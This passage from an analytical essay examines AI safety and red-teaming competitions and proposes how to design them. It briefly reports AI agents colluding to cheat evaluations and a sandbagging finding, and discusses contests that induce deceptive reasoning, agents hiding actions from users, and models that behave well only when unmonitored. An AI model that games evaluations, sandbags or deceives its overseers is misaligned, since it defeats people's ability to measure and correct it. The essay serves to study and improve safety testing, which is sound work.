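Unlike the final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, none of these competitions let attackers and defenders respond to each other within a round. TrojAI's defenders could improve their detectors, but the triggers stayed the same. In the red-teaming contests, attackers could keep refining their attacks while the models' developers waited for the results. Frequent rounds shorten that wait, but the developer of a deployed agent would try to block a successful attack as soon as it noticed one.

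The evidence that developers use the results is stronger than the evidence that the results have changed a deployed system. Gray Swan gave the 2025 attack data to the developers that sponsored the contest. After the later round, it gave each developer the attacks on that developer's models, and it gave the full data to two government institutes, one of which is part of NIST. Reflection AI's report on Beam also includes the injection contests in its account of safety testing.

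Fredrikson told Kahn that developers have made their models substantially more robust since 2024, but this doesn't show that the contests were the reason. For example, Dziemian and colleagues reran a fixed set of successful attacks and found that 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Google had released the newer model by November 2025, around the time of the contest, so it could hardly have trained it on that contest's attacks. The AI Cyber Challenge linked findings to repairs more directly, because it paid for patches.

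### Failures that contests rarely test

Most of these competitions concern either a single harmful output or action, or a trigger that the organisers planted. Both suit a contest because the organisers know what they are looking for and can quickly check whether an entrant has found it. Slow harms, groups of interacting agents and misbehaviour that occurs only when a system is unobserved have received much less attention. The public record may understate what developers have tested, since Gray Swan also runs private contests whose participants sign confidentiality agreements.

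An assistant might cause slow harm by giving slightly biased advice for months, with no single answer bad enough to count as a failure. The 2025 agent challenge allowed multi-turn conversations but scored specific violations. The later injection round allowed the agent only one turn. Entrants in the gpt-oss challenge could investigate slow harms, but they had only three weeks to find and document one.

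The competitions have also largely left out interacting agents. Reese and colleagues list AI agents and triggers in groups of learning agents among the subjects for future work. The 2026 injection contests do test agents, but in the published scenarios one agent works for one user, so a failure that arises only when many agents exchange messages would not occur. The latest contest may have included more complicated arrangements, although its rules required a human to direct each participating AI agent.

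AI entrants may now target the scoring itself. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that some 1,200 OpenAI agents worked together to cheat in evaluations before an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Organisers have begun to test deception. In May 2025 Gray Swan opened a contest on dangerous reasoning, in which entrants tried to make models reason deceptively and produce covertly harmful outputs. An attack had to work in every test case, and Gray Swan reports that about 7% of submissions succeeded. In the injection round published in 2026, an attack also had to make the agent hide what it had done from the user. In both contests, however, an attacker caused the deception. Poser likewise used models deliberately trained to misbehave, so the ones that should fail were known in advance.

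A model that misbehaves without an attacker, and only when it detects no monitoring, is harder to score. Organisers would not know in advance which models do this, and a model that detected the test might behave well for the whole contest. The sandbagging study from the gpt-oss challenge comes closer to testing this, because it reported a difference in behaviour in a publicly released model that nobody had modified to produce it.

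## How to design a safety competition that can find what its organisers did not expect

Organisers can let other people choose what to attack and pay them for kinds of failure the organisers had not listed, since no one can write a test for a failure that nobody has thought of. The evidence is strongest for letting attackers respond to finished defences. Few competitions have paid for new kinds of failure, so the case for doing so rests more on reasoning than on results.

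### Attackers who move last

VoicePrivacy, a series of competitions in disguising voices, shows how much the results can change when attackers respond. Entrants build software that hides who is speaking but keeps the words and, since 2024, the emotion. The organisers measure privacy by testing how well a speaker verification program recognises the disguised speakers. A higher equal error rate means better privacy, and at 50% the program does no better than chance.

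In 2024 every entry faced an attacking program of the same design, retrained on speech that the entry had disguised. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports that six of the 36 entries kept the program's error rate at 40% or higher. The organisers then held a second competition, in which teams attacked four of those six entries and three baseline systems. The best attacks lowered the error rates by 7 to 18 percentage points and changed the order of the systems (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025, *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge*). The first results had therefore overestimated privacy, although the best systems still kept the error rate above 25%.

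Attackers needed time and effort to reply. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2024) gave them from September to 5 December, and only 11 of the 41 registered teams submitted results. One team had the best attack on six of the seven systems. It used a stronger version of the organisers' own attack, adapting an existing speaker recognition model to disguised speech. The result is good evidence that attackers' replies correct inflated scores, but not that they uncover unexpected kinds of failure.

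*DFGC 2021* (Peng, Fan and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest with six one-week phases that alternated between making face-swapped images and detecting them. The organisers tested each new set of fakes on the previous week's detectors, and each new detector on the previous week's fakes. By the last round, nearly all the fakes came from methods other than the one used to make the training data, and many contained noise designed to mislead detectors. The median detector's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.68 and then to 0.60. The best detector's AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.85 but recovered to 0.94, so a good defender could still keep up. Attacking drew fewer submissions than detecting, with 397 in the last week of fakes and 1,050 in the last week of detection.

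More exchanges between attackers and defenders are not always worth the effort. *Designing an attack-defense game* (2023) describes a contest on financial transaction models in which the organisers tested each of 20 attacks against each of 20 defences, then repeated the exchange with negligible improvement. Organisers can plan for one reply and add another only if the first changes the results.

A competition also needs to let attackers explore without letting them win through sheer number of attempts. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* describes a contest that let attackers practise freely on the finished defences but limited their attempts in a separate scored stage.

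### Hidden attacks and independent judges

If entrants know every attack in advance, a high score may show only that they prepared for those attacks. Organisers should therefore withhold whole families of attack as well as individual examples. ASVspoof's organisers did this in 2015, which exposed the detectors' weakness against MaryTTS.

PAN, a long-running competition series on text analysis, gets many of its attacks from outside. Its entrants build detectors of AI-written text, and entrants in a partner competition, ELOQUENT, supply altered texts meant to get past them. *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) also describes a new task on watermarks, hidden marks that identify a text. An entrant's software adds a mark, the organisers alter the text in undisclosed ways, and the software must then find the mark. The software runs on the organisers' machines and can't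 carry information from the marking step to the detection step.

The people who build the baseline systems should not know the hidden attacks either. If they do, they may tune the baseline to those attacks, and a good new system will look worse than it is. A new system can also look better than it is if attackers tune their attacks against the baseline's design, as they did with surrogate detectors in ASVspoof 5. Keeping the two groups apart requires more staff, and a hidden family of attacks is unfamiliar only the first time it is used.

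Judging should be independent too. King remarks that the organiser's own system "somewhat suspiciously" came first in a 2024 voice-cloning contest. It may have been the best system, but keeping it out of the ranking would have avoided the suspicion. In a safety competition, the developer of the model under attack has a similar conflict of interest, because it would prefer findings to be judged minor. The developer should be able to correct factual mistakes but not vote.

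If a language model does the judging, it should come from a different developer than the models under test, and people should check a random sample of its verdicts, including some where the judge and the entrants agree. The main difficulty is finding qualified people. In a young field, many of the best judges want to enter the competition or already work for a developer.

### Paying for a new kind of failure

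A competition can run two tracks, one with a fixed list of harmful actions, as in Gray Swan's contests, and one with an open brief, as in OpenAI's gpt-oss challenge. The open track needs a substantial share of the prize money, because otherwise entrants will spend their time on the track where they know what counts as a success.

Judges also need a definition of "new". Organisers can publish a catalogue of known failures before the round, and judges can class a submission as a variant if a repair for any of those failures would also stop it. This rule would count the 63 near-identical prompt injections from Gray Swan's contest as one finding. Applying it takes judgement because the repair may not exist yet, so two judges should decide separately, without seeing the entrant's name, and publish their reasons.

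A finding should also be repeatable. The judges could test it ten times on a fresh copy of the model and require at least three failures. They could also run a harmless version of the same task ten times, so that an entrant cannot present a mistake the model often makes as a special weakness. A threshold of three in ten would exclude rare failures, so an entrant who claims one should be allowed to submit more runs.

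Paying a small sum for independent rediscoveries is also worthwhile, because it gives entrants a reason to report failures they suspect others have found. Organisers need those repeat reports to estimate the chance that the next report will describe a new kind of failure. Suppose 40 reports describe 12 kinds of failure, and eight of those kinds appear in only one report each. A method devised by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good puts the chance at 8/40, or 20%. If every kind had appeared more than once, the estimate would be zero. The method assumes that future entrants will search in the same way as past ones. Similar entrants can miss the same failure, as TREC's search systems missed the same documents.

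### Testing the test

The CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench challenge is a useful warning because its organisers published a frank account of what went wrong. Entrants improved AI agents that plan and carry out maintenance work on industrial equipment such as chillers, with separate tracks for planning and execution. In each track, teams saw their scores on 11 public scenarios, and the organisers later ran each team's best entry on 11 hidden scenarios with unfamiliar types of equipment.

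In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*, Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) report a correlation of 0.69 between public and hidden scores for planning, but −0.13 for execution. The public leader in execution fell from 73% to 45%. Their conclusion that the public execution score carried no information about hidden performance is too strong, because with only 13 entries, a correlation of −0.13 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. Each scenario was worth nine percentage points, so the leader's fall amounts to three scenarios. The hidden scenarios also involved different equipment, which makes it hard to separate chance from distribution shift. The safer conclusion is that 11 scenarios were too few to rank the teams reliably.

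A second problem was purely arithmetical. The organisers calculated each track's score as

C = 0.6·S_public + 0.3·S_hidden + 0.1·τ,

where τ measured semantic matching. The two S scores ran from 0 to 100, but τ ran from 0 to 1. A team with 70 in public, 50 in the hidden test and a τ of 0.5 therefore got 42 + 15 + 0.05 = 57.05. If τ had been on the same scale as the others, it would have added 5 points. Converting it would have swapped first and second place, which were only 0.23 points apart, and also third and fourth. Organisers can catch this mistake before launch by working out the most that each term can contribute, which here was 60, 30 and 0.1. That calculation also makes it obvious that the public scenarios, which teams could tune their agents to, counted twice as much as the hidden ones.

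Finally, one entry tied for the top public planning score, 73%, with available code equivalent to the organisers' starter template. Some teams had made their prompts about twelve times as long but scored no higher on the public test. If the organisers had first entered the unmodified template themselves, they would have seen how little room the public test left for improvement.

PAN's 2025 task on AI-generated plagiarism had a similar problem. Bevendorff and colleagues say the copied paragraphs were fairly easy to find with simple comparisons of meaning, so they are creating new data.

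Before releasing a safety test, organisers should try several deliberately inadequate entries. If the test measures whether an agent resists hijacking, the first entry might refuse every job, the second might do every job without any defence, and the third might use only the length and format of each file. If the third does well, the data contain an artefact like those in ASVspoof. These checks take little effort, but an outside group should try some too, because the organisers won't think of every flaw.

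### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose an agent survives 300 attacks without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099,

so the result bounds the failure rate at about 1% with 95% confidence. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials, and a bound of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials. An agent with a failure rate just under 1% could still fail nearly 100 times in 10,000 uses.

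The bound holds only under the conditions that Freiesleben and Zezulka set out for any benchmark score. One of these conditions, independence, is easy to overlook. If the 300 attacks are 30 attacks in ten wordings each, and all ten wordings of an attack succeed or fail together, there are only 30 independent trials and the bound rises to 9.5%.

The mix of attacks matters as much. If organisers run 30 trials of each of ten families of attack and see no failures, they can bound the failure rate at 1% for that mix, but only at 9.5% for any one family. Attackers will choose whichever family works best. To get a 1% bound for each family, organisers need 300 clean trials of each, or 3,000 in total. The results give no bound for a family that nobody tried.

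This is also a reason to publish worst-case scores beside averages. If one agent fails against 1% of attacks in each of three families and 9% in a fourth, its average is 3%. Another that fails against 4% in every family has a worse average, but a determined attacker who uses the most effective family will succeed less often against it. Averages can also hide differences between the people a system is supposed to protect. Against one VoicePrivacy entry, the attacker's error rate averaged about 30%, but it was 37% for men and 24% for women, so the entry protected women's identities much less well.

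VoicePrivacy's organisers define privacy as the lowest error rate that any attacker achieves. This is the right measure for security, but it depends on how many people attack each system. Organisers can pay attackers to cover the systems that nobody chose to attack. The lowest of many measurements is also partly luck, which organisers can reduce by picking the strongest attack on one half of the test data and reporting its error rate on the other half.

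### The LLM Olympiad

In *LLM Olympiad*, Cruz and Aji (2026) propose an occasional exam for language models in which entrants would not know even the type of task in advance. Outsiders would propose tasks, a committee would choose among them and keep its choices secret, and developers would then commit to one version of their model. The organisers would run every model with the same software and afterwards publish the tasks, code and results. To prove that they had not changed the tasks, they would publish a hash of the encrypted file beforehand, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file.

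Freezing the models before anyone sees the tasks is a good defence against tuning to a known test. Cruz and Aji cite a case in which developers tried up to 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and revealed only the best. Under Cruz and Aji's rules, a developer would have to choose one version without knowing its score.

The secret tasks can surprise the entrants, but somebody has to write each task and state which failure it should reveal, so the exam can't reveal a failure that no task author imagined. The open call for tasks helps more than the secrecy to find unexpected failures, because outsiders may think of problems that the committee would not. Cruz and Aji suggest a prize for the task with the "most diagnostic failure mode", but they also prefer tasks that a program can mark, which favours failures that are easy to recognise.

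Secrecy also leaves fewer people to find mistakes before they affect the scores. Cruz and Aji describe two models that made the same number of errors on a well-known set of school maths problems, but on a cleaned-up version, one made eight times as many errors as the other. They use this to argue for running all models with the same software, but that would not have fixed the faulty problems. Their plan does include checks for ambiguous tasks and requires rerunning every entry after any correction.

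The design is weaker for models that run only on their developers' servers, because organisers can't verify that developers are running the version they promised. Cruz and Aji would rank such models separately. They have not yet run a pilot. Their suggested first event has only five to ten tasks, so the choice of tasks could easily decide the winner.

### What the safeguards cost

New tasks make a competition less predictable, but they also make it harder to see progress. One PAN task is to find where a text changes author. After redefining it several times, the organisers have kept one definition and are replacing only the data, with fan fiction. Scores from different rounds will still not be directly comparable, so it would help to run one unchanged system in every round, as Cornell's group did at TREC. Repeating a task too closely can also put off entrants. The Blizzard Challenge in speech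 synthesis drew only nine entries in each of 2011 and 2012, which King reads as a sign of fading interest. It drew 15 in 2013, when the organisers changed the data substantially.

Publishing the attacks afterwards lets outsiders check the results, but it may also help criminals. For security-sensitive tasks, Cruz and Aji suggest delaying publication, removing the working part of an attack, or warning the affected developers first. Each of these measures makes the experiment harder to repeat. A reasonable compromise is to publish the kinds of attack and their success rates at once, give the full data to a few outside groups, and release the rest once the flaws are fixed. For downloadable models, some attacks may have to stay private for much longer.

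Organisers can easily underestimate a competition's complexity because each added requirement seems reasonable by itself. In 2022, VoicePrivacy entrants had to hide the speaker's identity while preserving the words, intonation, naturalness and differences between voices. King calls the design "excessively complex" and says that it attracted only a few participants, all academic. *The VoicePrivacy 2024 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2024) dropped the measures of intonation and of differences between voices, shortened the evaluation and moved most of the software to Python. Participation more than doubled, to 13 teams. The organisers also allowed more training data and ready-made models, which entrants had asked for, so simplification may not explain the whole increase.

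In the simpler design, the organisers dropped listening tests and used only automatic measures, although King reports that listeners had disagreed with the automatic measures in both earlier rounds. Organisers who simplify a test should say what they removed.

AssetOpsBench lost entrants at a later stage. Of 149 registered teams, 24 scored above zero and 11 were ranked in both tracks. Some teams presumably lost interest, but 53 of the 300 submission attempts failed because they did not meet the technical requirements.

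Publishing a list of what a round did not test takes almost no effort. Tomashenko and colleagues' paper on the 2024 VoicePrivacy round has a good one, covering languages other than English, children's voices, background noise and several people talking at once. But a list may not change what people work on, just as NIST's 1999 warning about links did not stop teams from losing interest in them. It needs to be backed by something binding, such as a rule that each new round must include at least one item from the previous round's list.

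### A three-round design

Imagine a competition for AI agents that do a company's purchasing. They read e-mail, compare suppliers and pay invoices in a simulated firm. Each round lasts six months:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack families | Five published, three hidden | The same eight, plus new kinds found in round 1 | All earlier families, plus new kinds found in round 2 |
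| Defenders | Submit an agent, which the organisers freeze | Repair it using round 1's attacks | Repair it using round 2's attacks |
| Attackers | Practise freely on the frozen agents, then make limited scored attempts | Do the same with the repaired agents | Do the same with the repaired agents |
| Added from the "not tested" list | Nothing | Several agents working together | Jobs that last for simulated months |

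One group makes the hidden attacks, another builds the baseline agent, and a third judges. None of them may enter. The prize money is split equally among three tracks, for defenders, attackers and people who find new kinds of failure, under the rules described above. Nobody has to enter more than one track, and the track for new kinds of failure requires only a report and a recording that the judges can replay.

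To rank the agents, the organisers take each attacker's best attack from the practice stage and run it in scenarios that nobody has seen. Each agent faces 300 trials per family, and its official score is its failure rate in its worst family. The organisers also publish its average and its result for each family. An agent must complete 90% of 300 harmless jobs as well, so that it can't win by refusing to work. With eight families plus the harmless jobs, each agent needs 2,700 runs. Twenty agents need 54,000, which would cost $27,000 at 50 cents a run. If only 30 attackers supply the attacks in a family, each attack appears ten times, so the organisers should calculate the uncertainty as if they had closer to 30 trials than 300.

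The organisers can partly compare rounds by repeating two measurements. They run the unchanged baseline agent against each round's new attacks, which shows whether attackers are improving. They also run round 1's attacks on each round's new agents. Defenders will have seen those attacks by round 2, so better results may reflect preparation for them. The organisers should therefore keep some of round 1's attacks unpublished for testing later agents.

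Several parts of this design have worked elsewhere, but nobody has tested the combination. The third round is the most doubtful part, because simulating months of work is expensive and few teams may enter. The organisers could shorten the jobs, but they would miss some of the slow failures they wanted to find.

Even if everything went to plan, the competition would miss failures that the judges did not recognise as harmful, and those that appear only in a real firm, where staff trust the agent or are too busy to check it. An agent that could distinguish the simulation from real work might behave well for all three rounds. Some attackers would keep their best methods to themselves, because a method that can steal from real companies may be worth more than the prize. The results would cover only the agents that developers chose to submit, which might not include the most capable ones they use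 themselves.
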